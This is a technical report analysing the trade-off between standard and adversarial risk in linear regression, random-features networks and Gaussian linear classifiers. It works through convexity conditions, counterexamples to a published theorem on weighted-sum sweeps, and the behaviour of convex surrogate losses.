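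If that ratio converges, training again approaches a ridge solution, with a penalty given by a fixed-point equation. However, Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser of adversarial risk, although a suitable one does in ordinary least squares without noise. An unsuitable learning rate could put a model at the wrong place on the ridge path, or past the most robust end. Solving for $\gamma$ directly avoids the problem when $\Sigma$ and $v$ are known or well estimated.

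Stopping early is a third way to move along the path. *Robust Linear Regression* shows that, for Euclidean attacks, gradient descent started from zero and run for a time of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ attains the best adversarial risk up to a constant, so a stronger adversary calls for less training. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) reports a similar pattern in neural networks fitted to regression data. As training error kept falling, standard risk rose only mildly, if at all, while adversarial risk rose much more, and adversarial risk reached its lowest point considerably earlier in training. No theorem about ridge solutions covers those networks, so changing the stopping time is a useful way to adjust the tradeoff there, but not a way to trace the frontier exactly.

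## Approximating adversarial risk, and where the weak-adversary condition comes from

For a random features model, the exact adversarial risk is convex in $\theta$ at every budget, but it's hard to calculate even at a single $\theta$. With $\theta$ fixed, the adversary searches for the input that maximizes the squared error, which can have many local maxima.

A search for the worst perturbation can fail even on the two-feature network from the second section. With $\theta=(-1,-2)$ and a budget of 1, the loss at the data point $x=0$, $y=1$ is 1. Raising $x$ to 1 increases the loss to 4, and lowering $x$ to $-1$ increases it to 9. A search that starts slightly to the right of 0 climbs to 4 and stops there.

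The networks of Mehrabi and colleagues have ten inputs and 250 to 1,000 features. In their proofs each feature is a ReLU, which outputs $\max(u,0)$, so it switches on or off as the input crosses a flat boundary. By this report's count, about 37 of 250 such boundaries pass within 0.2 of a typical input, and about 147 of 1,000. Between boundaries the squared error is convex in the input, so a search for its maximum can stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. Concavity would rule this out.

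### The first-order approximation

If the budget is small, one can replace the loss near each data point by its tangent. Write $f_\theta(x)=\phi(x)^{\mathsf T}\theta$ for the prediction and $\nabla f_\theta(x)$ for its gradient with respect to the input. Moving the input by $\delta$ changes the squared error by about $g^{\mathsf T}\delta$, where $g=-2(y-f_\theta(x))\nabla f_\theta(x)$. A Wasserstein adversary wants to make the average of $g^{\mathsf T}\delta$ as large as possible while keeping the average of $\|\delta\|^2$ at or below $\varepsilon^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it should move each point in the direction of its own $g$, by a distance proportional to the length of $g$. This gains $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2}$, so

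$$\mathsf{AR}(\theta)\approx\mathsf{SR}(\theta)+2\varepsilon V(\theta),\qquad V(\theta)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f_\theta(x))^2\,\|\nabla f_\theta(x)\|^2\big]}.$$

$V$ is the root mean square of the error times the input gradient. By this measure, a model is vulnerable if its output changes quickly with the input where its error is large.

Mehrabi and colleagues derive the formula from general theorems about small Wasserstein budgets. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) proves that, at $\varepsilon=0$, the best achievable worst-case loss grows at a rate equal to the root mean square of the loss gradient. It also identifies the shift along the gradient as the approximate worst case. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) proves a version for a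 fixed model and a finite sample. Its theorem also covers the norm-bounded adversary, for which the mean of $|y-f_\theta(x)|\,\|\nabla f_\theta(x)\|$ replaces the root mean square.

In the two-point example of the first section, $V=\sqrt{(25+0)/2}\approx3.54$. With a budget of 0.1, the approximation gives $0.5+0.707=1.207$, while the exact Wasserstein risk is 1.457. The difference of 0.25 is $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2$. Expanding the closed formula for the Wasserstein adversary shows that the approximation omits exactly this term for any linear model.

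Gao and colleagues show that if the input gradient of the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the approximation is off by at most $L\varepsilon^2$. For a linear model, $L=2\|\theta\|^2$, so their bound is twice the true error. Since $L$ depends on $\theta$, no budget makes the approximation accurate for all parameters at once, so one first has to show that the relevant parameters stay bounded.

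ReLU features also break an assumption. The theorem that Mehrabi and colleagues use requires the gradient to vary continuously with the input, and a ReLU's gradient jumps at its boundary. They check the theorem's limit on how fast the gradient can grow but don't check continuity. The gap looks repairable for a fixed model with $V>0$. When points move by about $\varepsilon$, only a fraction of order $\varepsilon$ can cross a given boundary, and each gains at most order $\varepsilon$ extra, so the additional error should be of order $\varepsilon^2$. (This is a heuristic argument, not a proof.)

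An error of order $\varepsilon^2$ can matter because the trade-off itself can be that small. Bartl and colleagues prove that optimising the model against the adversary brings no first-order gain over keeping a model that was best without one, so the fall in adversarial risk along the frontier shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$ does. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) cites a related result by Fiechtner and Blanchet, who measure regret instead of loss. They find that the first-order sensitivity vanishes at the minimiser of the ordinary empirical risk, so a second-order expansion is needed.

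Much of the error cancels when frontier models are compared, because they are close together at small budgets and the omitted term is nearly the same for all of them. In the running example from the previous section, with noise variance 1 and $\|\theta_0\|=1$, exact adversarial risk falls by 0.0110 along the frontier at a budget of 0.1, while the approximation falls by 0.0092. At a budget of 0.2 the figures are 0.048 and 0.034, so the approximation understates by nearly 30% how much robust training can reduce adversarial risk.

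### Being close to a convex function is not enough

Mehrabi and colleagues can't infer that the approximation is convex just because the exact risk is, since even a tiny approximation error can have a large second derivative. For example, $\theta^2+0.001\sin(100\theta)$ is never more than 0.001 away from the convex function $\theta^2$, but it isn't convex, because its second derivative, $2-10\sin(100\theta)$, falls as low as $-8$.

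A linear model with one feature shows the problem in the approximation itself. (The example is worked out here.) Let $x$ have variance 1 and mean 0, and let $y=x$ without noise, so that $\theta_0=1$. The exact risk is $(|\theta-1|+\varepsilon|\theta|)^2$, which is convex for every $\varepsilon$. The approximation is

$$(\theta-1)^2+2\varepsilon|\theta||\theta-1|.$$

Between 0 and 1, the approximation has second derivative $2-4\varepsilon$. Elsewhere the approximation curves upwards, and its slope jumps up at the kinks at 0 and 1. So it is convex if and only if $\varepsilon\le\tfrac12$.

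The omitted term $\varepsilon^2\theta^2$ accounts for the difference. It adds $2\varepsilon^2$ to the second derivative, which brings the total to $2(1-\varepsilon)^2$. This is never negative, and it is positive at both $\varepsilon=0.4$ and $\varepsilon=0.6$. The restriction to weak adversaries therefore comes entirely from the approximation.

For $\tfrac12<\varepsilon\le 1$, the approximation still decreases as $\theta$ goes from 0 to 1, so gradient descent still reaches the minimum at $\theta=1$. When $\varepsilon>1$, $\theta=0$ becomes a second local minimum. A solver that starts at a negative $\theta$ gets stuck there with a value of 1, although the value at $\theta=1$ is 0.

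That value of 0 is misleading. The approximation multiplies the input gradient by the error, so a model that fits perfectly appears unaffected by attacks at any budget. Its exact adversarial risk is $\varepsilon^2$. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1, the zero model has lower exact adversarial risk than the perfect fit, which creates a real trade-off that the approximation misses.

### A condition that makes the approximation convex

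For small enough budgets, we can still reach Mehrabi and colleagues' conclusion by a different argument, worked out here. $\mathsf{SR}$ curves upwards, and the argument limits how sharply $V$ can curve downwards.

Take a step $h$ from $\theta$. The quantity inside $V$, the error times the input gradient, becomes

$$(y-f_\theta-f_h)(\nabla f_\theta+\nabla f_h).$$

Multiplied out, this is a part that is affine in $h$, minus the product $f_h\nabla f_h$. The root mean square of the affine part is a convex function of $h$. By the triangle inequality, removing the product changes the root mean square by at most

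$$b(h)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[f_h(x)^2\,\|\nabla f_h(x)\|^2\big]}.$$

So $V(\theta+h)$ is bounded below by a convex function of $h$ minus $b(h)$, with equality at $h=0$. Doubling $h$ quadruples $b(h)$, so $b$ behaves like a quadratic. Let $\beta$ be twice the largest value of $b(h)$ over steps $h$ of length one. Then the curvature of $V$ is never below $-\beta$, so $V(\theta)+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ is convex.

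Optimisation researchers call such a function weakly convex. Drusvyatskiy and Paquette (2016), in *Efficiency of minimizing compositions of convex functions and smooth maps*, study the general form, a convex function applied to a smooth map. The relevant constant is the steepness of the convex function multiplied by the rate at which the map's derivative changes. $V$ fits this form because it applies a norm, whose steepness is 1, to a map that is quadratic in $\theta$.

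Now let $m$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix $\mathbb{E}[\phi(x)\phi(x)^{\mathsf T}]$. It is the smallest value of $\mathbb{E}[f_h(x)^2]$ over steps of length one, so the curvature of $\mathsf{SR}$ is at least $2m$ in every direction. With the approximation in place of $\mathsf{AR}$, the weighted sum is $(1+\lambda)\mathsf{SR}+2\varepsilon V$. Its curvature is at least $2(1+\lambda)m-2\varepsilon\beta$, and it is therefore convex whenever

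$$\varepsilon\ \le\ (1+\lambda)\,\frac{m}{\beta}.$$

In the one-feature example, $m=1$ and $\beta=2$, so at $\lambda=0$ the condition gives a budget threshold of exactly $\tfrac12$. The condition also depends on the weight, because a larger $\lambda$ puts more of the convex $\mathsf{SR}$ into the sum. For a budget above the $\lambda=0$ threshold, a sweep can therefore be safe at its accurate end and unsafe at its robust end.

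The adversary has to be weaker when the features vary faster with the input, so no single threshold works for every problem. Suppose the only feature is $\sqrt2\sin(kx)$, where $x$ is uniform over a full period, and the target equals the feature. The same calculation gives $b=k/\sqrt2$ for a step of length one, and at $\lambda=0$ the approximation is convex only up to $\varepsilon=0.71/k$, which is 0.07 for $k=10$.

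Noise in the answers makes the approximation easier to keep convex. For one linear feature of variance 1 and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the exact threshold is

$$\varepsilon\ \le\ (1+\lambda)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\theta_0^2}}{2|\theta_0|},$$

which is never below the noiseless value $(1+\lambda)/2$. With $\sigma=\theta_0=1$ it is 0.71 at $\lambda=0$. Noise keeps the errors from getting small, and if they had constant size $V$ would simply be a norm of the parameters, which is convex.

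### Many nearly redundant features

The condition is least useful for wide networks. When two features are almost the same, raising one's parameter and lowering the other's barely changes the prediction, so $m$ is close to zero. $\beta$ doesn't shrink with $m$, because $\beta$ depends on the direction in which $V$ can bend most.

The sharper test is to compare the two curvatures in each direction separately. The same proof shows that the weighted sum is convex if, for every step $h$ that changes the predictions,

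$$\varepsilon\ \le\ (1+\lambda)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_h(x)^2]}{2\,b(h)}.$$

The table shows the results of both tests at $\lambda=0$ for two ReLU features. Inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere, as in Mehrabi and colleagues' experiment. The angle is between the features' first-layer weight vectors.

| Angle | $m$ | Largest budget by $m/\beta$ | Largest budget by direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.196 | 0.093 | 0.31 |
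| 10° | 0.0073 | 0.0026 | 0.19 |
| 1° | 0.000076 | 0.000027 | 0.07 |

As the features become redundant, $m/\beta$ collapses, while the test by direction falls much more slowly. $m$ is small mostly because the difference between two similar features is a small function. The input gradient of that difference is mostly small too, and the ratio in the test by direction takes both into account. The remaining fall is a real effect of the ReLU boundaries, because where one feature is on and the other is off, their difference has a steep gradient however close the features are.

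The test by direction can't be improved in general. If the data are noiseless and the target is $f_{\theta_0}$ for some $\theta_0$, then $V(t\theta_0)=t(1-t)\,b(\theta_0)$ for $t$ between 0 and 1. Along this line, the approximation is not convex once the budget exceeds the bound for $h=\theta_0$.

In their proof, Mehrabi and colleagues also use a positive lower bound on the eigenvalue $m$ to keep the minimisers bounded, so that one error bound covers all of them. To get the lower bound on $m$, they write the second-moment matrix as an infinite sum of positive semidefinite terms and keep only the quadratic one. For ten inputs that term has rank at most 55, because there are only 55 distinct products of two coordinates. With 250 features it is therefore zero in at least 195 directions and gives no positive bound. This count isn't in the paper.

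A weaker form of their conclusion still holds. With probability one, random weights give each ReLU a different boundary, so no combination of different ReLUs can cancel exactly. Then $m$ is positive for each network and its minimisers are bounded. But the bound may be very large, and the argument does not rule out that it grows with the width.

### When losing convexity loses models

An approximation that isn't convex in $\theta$ can still have a convex frontier. In the running example, the approximation stops being convex at a budget of 0.71, but its frontier is convex at every budget, so weighted sums can still reach every model on it except the least-squares endpoint. A calculation done for this report shows that the same holds whenever there is one linear feature of variance 1 and $|\theta_0|\le\sigma$, meaning that the signal is no stronger than the noise.

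With a stronger signal, a sweep can miss a lot. Let $\theta_0=1.5$, $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, and compare three models:

| $\theta$ | SR | Approximate AR | Exact AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 1.44 | 3.45 | 4.15 |
| 0.45 | 2.10 | 3.41 | 3.61 |
| 0 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

All three models are Pareto-optimal under both the exact and the approximate risk. Each minimises some weighted sum when the exact risk is used, but under the approximation the middle model lies above the straight line between the other two and so minimises no weighted sum. As $\lambda$ falls past 0.11, the minimiser of the approximate weighted sum jumps from about $\theta=0.83$ to $\theta=0$. Sweeping $\lambda$ therefore misses every model in between, although the exact frontier includes every $\theta$ from 0 to 1.5.

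The solver is also less reliable where the approximation isn't convex. Drusvyatskiy and Paquette analyse the prox-linear method, which replaces the smooth map with its tangent at each step and solves the resulting convex problem. They prove that the method gets close to a nearly stationary point, but such a point may not be a global minimiser when the objective isn't convex.

### The random features experiment

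Mehrabi and colleagues used the approximation to trace frontiers for networks of 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 random features. The target was a random quadratic function of ten inputs, with added noise of standard deviation 2. They set $\varepsilon=0.2$, estimated the risks from 500,000 sampled inputs, and ran gradient descent on the weighted sum for each $\lambda$. They repeated this for 15 random draws of the first layer at each width.

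As the networks got wider, both risks fell and the curves from different draws moved closer together, but the trade-off remained and the frontier did not get shorter. Mehrabi and colleagues describe the experiment as a first attempt to answer their question of whether a richer class of models could remove the trade-off.

With noisy answers, we should expect the trade-off to persist however wide the network is, by the argument that the third section gave for the least-squares model. Even if a network were wide enough to represent the target exactly, shrinking all its trained parameters by a small enough fraction would lower $V$ and barely raise standard risk, because the network would become less steep while the noise kept its errors from vanishing.

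The experiment can't show how good the approximation was, because the adversarial risks it plots are also approximate. A linear model gives a rough estimate of the error. The plot covers standard risks from 4.05 to 4.35 and adversarial risks from 5.15 to 5.5, so the gap is around 1.1. A linear model with the same gap would have $\|\theta\|\approx1.3$, and the approximation would leave out $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2\approx0.07$, a fifth of the plot's vertical range. Part of this error would shift the whole curve and part would change its shape. The error for a random features model could be larger or smaller, and measuring it would require attacking the trained networks.

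The paper also doesn't check that a budget of 0.2 is small enough for convexity. The test by direction doesn't settle this. A single ReLU feature limits the guarantee at $\lambda=0$ to 0.35, a pair of features 10° apart limits it to 0.19, just below the budget, and combinations of many features can only lower it further. But the test ignores noise, and the noise here was large. For one linear feature with $\sigma=2$ and $\theta_0=1$, the exact threshold is 1.12, well above the budget. The agreement between random draws is also mildly reassuring, since a solver that kept stopping at bad local minima would probably have produced more scattered curves. The objective may well have been convex over the whole sweep, but the published argument doesn't prove it.

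### Charging the adversary for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) handle small perturbations without a tangent. They replace the budget with a charge for distance, as in the duality proof for linear regression. Bartl and colleagues describe the aim as stochastic gradient algorithms with built-in robustness. With a charge of $\gamma$ per unit of squared distance, the adversary's problem at a data point $(x,y)$ is to find

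$$\psi_\gamma(\theta;(x,y))=\max_{x'}\ \big\{\ell(\theta;(x',y))-\gamma\|x'-x\|^2\big\}.$$

If the input gradient of the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the expression in braces is concave in $x'$ when $\gamma\ge L/2$. It then has no false peaks, so gradient ascent finds the worst input.

By the same duality, adversarial risk is the minimum over $\gamma\ge0$ of $\gamma\varepsilon^2+\mathbb{E}[\psi_\gamma]$. For small $\varepsilon$, the minimising $\gamma$ is about $V(\theta)/\varepsilon$, so a weak adversary here is one whose budget $\varepsilon$ is below roughly $2V(\theta)/L$. This threshold concerns whether one can compute the adversary's best move. The exact risk is convex in $\theta$ on either side of it.

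That suggests a way to trace the exact frontier for random features with a smooth activation. For each $\lambda$, minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathsf{SR}(\theta)+\gamma\varepsilon^2+\mathbb{E}\big[\psi_\gamma(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

over $\theta$ and $\gamma$ together. For any fixed move by the adversary, the expression is convex in $\theta$ and linear in $\gamma$, so it is jointly convex, and so is the maximum over moves. If the best $\gamma$ is at least $L/2$, both sides of the problem are tractable near the solution and no first-order approximation is needed. (The construction is worked out here and has not been tested.) Fixing $\gamma$ in advance would be simpler, but it would give different models different budgets and trace the frontier of another risk.

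The method fails for ReLU features because their gradients jump, so no finite $L$ exists. In the tiny network with $\theta=(-1,-1)$, the loss at the data point $x=0$, $y=1$ is $(1+|x'|)^2$ when the adversary moves the input to $x'$. For any penalty $\gamma>1$, the adversary's objective has two equal peaks at $x'=\pm1/(\gamma-1)$ with a dip between them. Raising $\gamma$ brings the peaks closer together but never merges them.

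### Curvature supplied by the adversary

Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang prove that when the loss depends on a linear prediction and the Wasserstein budget is small, the exact robust objective can be strongly convex near its minimiser even when the ordinary objective isn't. A strongly convex function has curvature bounded away from zero, which makes minimisation faster and the minimiser unique.

In linear regression, the extra curvature comes from $\|\theta\|$. In the example of a measurement recorded twice, with $x=(z,z)$, standard risk is flat in the direction $(1,-1)$, so $m=0$. But $\|\theta\|$ increases in that direction from $(1,1)$, and so does the exact adversarial risk $(\sqrt{\mathsf{SR}}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|)^2$. With noise variance 1 and a budget of 0.1, the adversarial risk has curvature 0.16 in that direction at $(1,1)$.

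The condition $\varepsilon\le(1+\lambda)m/\beta$ would allow no positive budget in this example. The test by direction does not rule out a positive budget here, since the step $(1,-1)$ leaves every prediction unchanged and $b(h)=0$. So redundant features need not prevent a sweep from working for linear models. For random features, the prediction isn't linear in the input, and the strong-convexity result doesn't apply.

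## Classification error, which is not convex

People usually judge a classifier by its zero-one error. For a linear classifier, the zero-one loss is 1 if the margin $y\,x^{\mathsf T}\theta$ is zero or negative, and 0 otherwise. Mehrabi and colleagues state that this loss "is convex in θ", and their theorem for classifiers depends on that claim, as noted in the third section.

Classification error is not convex in $\theta$. Take a single data point with $x=1$ and $y=1$. The classifier $\theta=1$ has margin 1 and loss 0, and $\theta=-3$ has margin $-3$ and loss 1. Their average, $\theta=-1$, has margin $-1$ and loss 1, but convexity would allow at most $\tfrac12$. None of these margins is zero, so the result doesn't depend on how ties are counted.

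Averaging over the data doesn't make classification error convex either. A convex function that rises along some line keeps rising at least as fast further along, so a convex function that is defined for all parameter values and bounded above must be constant. Both risks lie between 0 and 1, so each can be convex only if it is the same for every classifier.

The sentence appears in the January 2021 preprint, and review did not remove it from the version that Mehrabi and colleagues published at the ICML machine-learning conference later that year.

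### What depends on the false sentence

The data come from a mixture of two Gaussian classes, where inputs with label $y$ have mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The classifier predicts the sign of $x^{\mathsf T}\theta$, with no intercept. The adversary is a Wasserstein adversary that may measure moves in any $\ell_r$ norm. Theorem 3.6 of the paper states that the minimisers of $\lambda\,\mathsf{SR}+\mathsf{AR}$, for all $\lambda\ge0$, give the whole frontier.

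Minimisers at positive weights are Pareto-optimal even without convexity, so this half of the theorem still holds. The curves in the paper therefore consist of points on the Pareto frontier, as long as the solver found global minima. There is no proof that they include every point on the frontier.

The formulas for the two risks don't use convexity, but the printed formula for adversarial risk has a separate error. The proof subtracts a penalty of $\gamma/2$ per unit of squared distance but adds $\gamma\varepsilon^2$ for the adversary's budget, where duality gives $\gamma\varepsilon^2/2$. The formula therefore gives the risk for a budget $\sqrt2$ times the stated budget.

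Remark 3.7 of the paper still holds in full. With $\Sigma=I$ and the Euclidean norm, the frontier shrinks to a single point, and the classifier $\theta=\mu$ minimizes both risks. The published proof needs only that both risks fall as $a=\mu^{\mathsf T}\theta/\|\theta\|$ rises. They fall because the signed distance from an input to the decision boundary, positive on the correct side, is $a$ plus standard Gaussian noise. Raising $a$ increases this distance for every input, which lowers the risk with and without an adversary, and $a$ is largest when $\theta$ points along $\mu$.

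### Gaussian classes and a weak norm-bounded adversary

For a norm-bounded adversary, a different argument shows that weighted sums find much more of the Pareto front than one point. The argument, derived here, uses the same Gaussian classes and linear classifiers without an intercept.

The margin $y\,x^{\mathsf T}\theta$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu^{\mathsf T}\theta$ and variance $\theta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\theta$, and an attack lowers it by up to $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. Multiplying $\theta$ by a positive number changes no prediction, so we can scale every classifier until the variance is 1. Then

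$$\mathsf{SR}(\theta)=\Phi(-\mu^{\mathsf T}\theta),\qquad \mathsf{AR}(\theta)=\Phi(\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*-\mu^{\mathsf T}\theta),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. The expressions inside $\Phi$ are convex in $\theta$, since one is linear and the other is a norm plus a linear function. $\Phi$ itself is increasing everywhere, but it is convex only below zero, where its value is at most $\tfrac12$.

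When we mix the parameters of two classifiers whose risks are all at most $\tfrac12$, the new expressions inside $\Phi$ are at most the mixtures of the old ones. Because $\Phi$ is convex and increasing below zero, its new values are also at most the mixtures of its old values. The mixed parameters usually have variance below 1, so we scale them back up. This multiplies both expressions by a number greater than 1, and since neither is positive, neither risk rises. The resulting classifier has risks no greater than the mixtures of the original risks, which is the condition the third section gave for the region $G$ to be convex.

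That leaves the classifiers with adversarial risk above $\tfrac12$. The classifier with the lowest standard risk is $\theta=\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If its adversarial risk is at most $\tfrac12$, it beats all of them under attack and is at least as good on clean data, so they can't affect the frontier. Writing out this condition gives

$$\varepsilon\ \le\ \frac{\mu^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu}{\|\Sigma^{-1}\mu\|_*}.$$

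Here the restriction to weak adversaries matters for the exact adversarial risk. The right-hand side is the distance, in the attack's norm, from a class centre to the decision boundary of the best standard classifier. (Mehrabi and colleagues use the same formula for the distance from an input to a boundary.) Below this threshold, the frontier is convex and weighted sums can reach all of it, except possibly the end with the least standard risk, even though neither risk is convex in the parameters.

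For example, let $\mu=(2,1)$ and $\Sigma=I$, and let the adversary change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. The threshold is $5/3$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the best standard classifier is $(2,1)$, which has standard risk $0.013$ and adversarial risk $0.186$. The most robust classifier is $(1,0)$, which has standard risk $0.023$ and adversarial risk $0.159$.

The classifiers in between are also easy to compute. Since $\Phi$ is increasing, a classifier is Pareto-optimal for the two risks exactly when it is Pareto-optimal for the two expressions inside $\Phi$. Those expressions are convex, and minimising any weighted sum of them amounts to maximising $\mu^{\mathsf T}\theta-t\|\theta\|_*$ for some $t$ between 0 and $\varepsilon$, with the variance capped at 1. The frontier therefore consists of the most robust classifier for each budget $t$ from 0 to $\varepsilon$. In the example, these classifiers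 are $(2-t,\,1-t)$ for $t$ from 0 to 1.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With $\Sigma=I$ and a Euclidean attack, the frontier is a single point at every budget, including those above the threshold.

### A strong adversary and a threshold on a line

Once the best standard classifier does worse than chance under attack, $\Phi$ enters its concave range and the frontier can become non-convex. The simplest case has a single input and two equally likely classes, $N(\mu,1)$ and $N(-\mu,1)$, where $\mu>0$. A classifier predicts the positive class above a threshold $b$, which can be arbitrarily large, so the constant classifier is included as a limit.

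An adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ in effect moves each class centre a distance $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong side. With $d=\varepsilon-\mu$, the risks are

$$\mathsf{SR}(b)=\tfrac12\big[\Phi(b-\mu)+\Phi(-b-\mu)\big],\qquad \mathsf{AR}(b)=\tfrac12\big[\Phi(d+b)+\Phi(d-b)\big].$$

Both are the same for $b$ and $-b$, so we need only consider $b\ge0$. Standard risk rises with $b$. If $\varepsilon$ is below $\mu$, adversarial risk rises too, and $b=0$ is best on both. If $\varepsilon$ is above $\mu$, adversarial risk falls as $b$ grows, so every $b\ge0$ is Pareto-optimal. Dividing the two derivatives gives the steepness of the frontier, meaning how much adversarial risk falls per unit of extra standard risk:

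$$-\frac{\mathsf{AR}'(b)}{\mathsf{SR}'(b)}=e^{(\mu^2-d^2)/2}\,\frac{\sinh(bd)}{\sinh(b\mu)}.$$

A convex frontier gets flatter as standard risk rises. That happens here if $d<\mu$, which means $\varepsilon<2\mu$. At $\varepsilon=2\mu$ the ratio is 1 for every $b$, and the frontier is the straight line $\mathsf{AR}=1-\mathsf{SR}$. When $\varepsilon>2\mu$, the frontier gets steeper as standard risk rises, so it is concave throughout.

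The table gives the risks for $\mu=1$ and one budget on each side of 2.

| Classifier | SR | AR, $\varepsilon=1.5$ | AR, $\varepsilon=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b=0$ | 0.159 | 0.691 | 0.933 |
| $b=1$ | 0.261 | 0.621 | 0.843 |
| $b=2$ | 0.421 | 0.530 | 0.654 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With $\varepsilon=1.5$, the weight $\lambda=0.65$ selects $b=1$ and $\lambda=0.47$ selects $b=2$. Any weight above about 0.73 selects $b=0$, and smaller positive weights reach every other threshold. With $\varepsilon=2.5$, the minimiser is $b=0$ for $\lambda$ above 1.27 and the constant classifier for $\lambda$ below it. At 1.27 itself those two tie at a weighted sum of about 1.135, while $b=1$ comes to 1.175. No weight ever selects $b=1$ or any other threshold in between. (A later section shows how to recover $b=1$, and how to beat it by choosing between classifiers at random.)

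How much this matters in practice is debatable. When $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\mu$, every threshold in the table is wrong more than half the time under attack, and the constant classifier does better. An engineer facing such an adversary would probably look for better inputs before a better threshold. Still, someone who expects attacks to be rare could reasonably want $b=1$, and a sweep would give them the impression that no such compromise exists.

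### A counterexample with a Wasserstein adversary

The classifiers in the previous example do badly under attack, and the adversary isn't the one in Theorem 3.6. The theorem doesn't hold for Wasserstein adversaries, even weak ones, because they attack zero-one error unusually efficiently.

Its budget limits the average squared move, so the cheapest errors come from inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close to the boundary. Suppose it pushes every such input within a distance $D$ across. For small $D$, these inputs make up a share of the data proportional to $D$, and each costs at most $D^2$, so the average squared move is proportional to $D^3$. A budget of $\varepsilon$ therefore pays for a strip whose width is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and the extra error grows in the same way. It rises infinitely fast at $\varepsilon=0$ and then levels off, which is concave behaviour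 even when adversarial risk is far below $\tfrac12$. (It also means that zero-one error has no first-order approximation of the kind used for random features.)

The following counterexample, worked out here, shows how this can produce a dent. The data have two independent features. The first has mean $\pm1$ and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean $\pm0.01$ and standard deviation 0.01, with both signs set by the class. The features are equally informative, but the second is a hundred times easier to tamper with relative to its scale. The adversary has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.005, so it can change each feature by at most that amount. Consider classifiers that predict the sign of $x_1+100c\,x_2$, where $c$ is the weight on the second feature relative to the first when both are scaled to standard deviation 1.

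| $c$ | SR | AR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 | 0.175 |
| 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.219 |
| 0.4 | 0.097 | 0.279 |

All three classifiers are Pareto-optimal. Adversarial risk rises with $c$, and any classifier that matches the standard risk of $c=0.1$ must put at least as much relative weight on the fragile feature. But $c=0.1$ has a lower weighted sum than $c=0$ only if $\lambda$ is above about 2.0, and a lower one than $c=0.4$ only if $\lambda$ is below about 1.5, so no value of $\lambda$ makes $c=0.1$ minimize the weighted sum.

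So both the proof and the conclusion of Theorem 3.6 are wrong. The departure from convexity is small, since the point for $c=0.1$ lies only 0.007 above the line between its neighbours. But the example doesn't rely on an overwhelming adversary, because each of these classifiers is wrong less than 30% of the time under attack.

On the same data, the frontier is convex for a norm-bounded adversary with the same budget. The threshold from the Gaussian condition is $2/101\approx0.020$, four times the budget. The two adversaries gave the same family of models for linear regression and differed only in the weights, but for classification, the choice of adversary can determine whether a sweep over the weights finds every Pareto-optimal model.

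### Replacing zero-one error with a convex surrogate

Few people minimise zero-one error directly, because doing so is NP-hard in general. They usually train with a surrogate loss instead, which is a convex function of the margin. The standard choices are the hinge and logistic losses. With a linear classifier and a norm-bounded adversary, these losses meet all four conditions in the second section, so both surrogate risks are convex at every budget and a sweep finds almost every model that is Pareto-optimal for them.

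However, the sweep traces the Pareto frontier of the surrogate risks. A model that is a good compromise between two logistic risks may be a poor compromise between two error rates, and vice versa.

The threshold example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose we train a score $wx+v$ with the logistic loss, so that the threshold is $b=-v/w$. Swapping the two classes and reversing the line leaves the data unchanged, so both logistic risks are the same for $v$ and $-v$. Both are strictly convex in $v$, and the average of $v$ and $-v$ is 0, so replacing any nonzero $v$ with 0 lowers both risks, for any weight and budget. Under this surrogate loss, the only threshold that can be Pareto-optimal is therefore $b=0$.

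As $\lambda$ falls, the sweep shrinks $w$ instead of moving the threshold. It reaches $w=0$ when $(1+\lambda)\mu\le\varepsilon$, and the classifier then gives every input a score of zero. With $\mu=1$ and $\varepsilon=1.5$, this happens for every $\lambda$ up to 0.5. The sweep therefore finds only the error rates of $b=0$ and, if a tied score counts as a fixed answer, those of the constant classifier. It misses everything in between, even though the zero-one frontier is convex at this budget and a sweep over the actual error rates would have found every threshold.

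### Whether convex surrogates are consistent under attack

Researchers have mostly studied a narrower question about only the robust end of the frontier, which is whether training that drives the surrogate's adversarial risk to its minimum also drives adversarial zero-one error to its minimum. A surrogate is called consistent if this always holds. Without an adversary, and with no restriction on the form of the classifier, the hinge, logistic and squared losses are all consistent.

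With an adversary, convex losses lose this property. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss of the margin is calibrated for adversarial zero-one error with linear models. Calibration is consistency checked at one input at a time. They scale the models so that $\theta$ has length one, which means an attack with budget $\varepsilon$ succeeds exactly when the margin is at most $\varepsilon$. The adversarial loss is therefore the ordinary zero-one loss shifted right by $\varepsilon$.

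The proof uses inputs whose two labels are equally likely. Let $\phi$ be the convex surrogate and $s$ the classifier's score at such an input. The expected surrogate loss is $\tfrac12[\phi(s)+\phi(-s)]$, which is convex and symmetric around zero, so $s=0$ minimises it. For the logistic loss, this expected loss is 0.693 at $s=0$ and 0.813 at $s=1$. But a score near zero is the worst possible score under attack, because the adversary can cause an error whichever label is correct. The adversarial error there is 1, compared with $\tfrac12$ for a score well away from zero.

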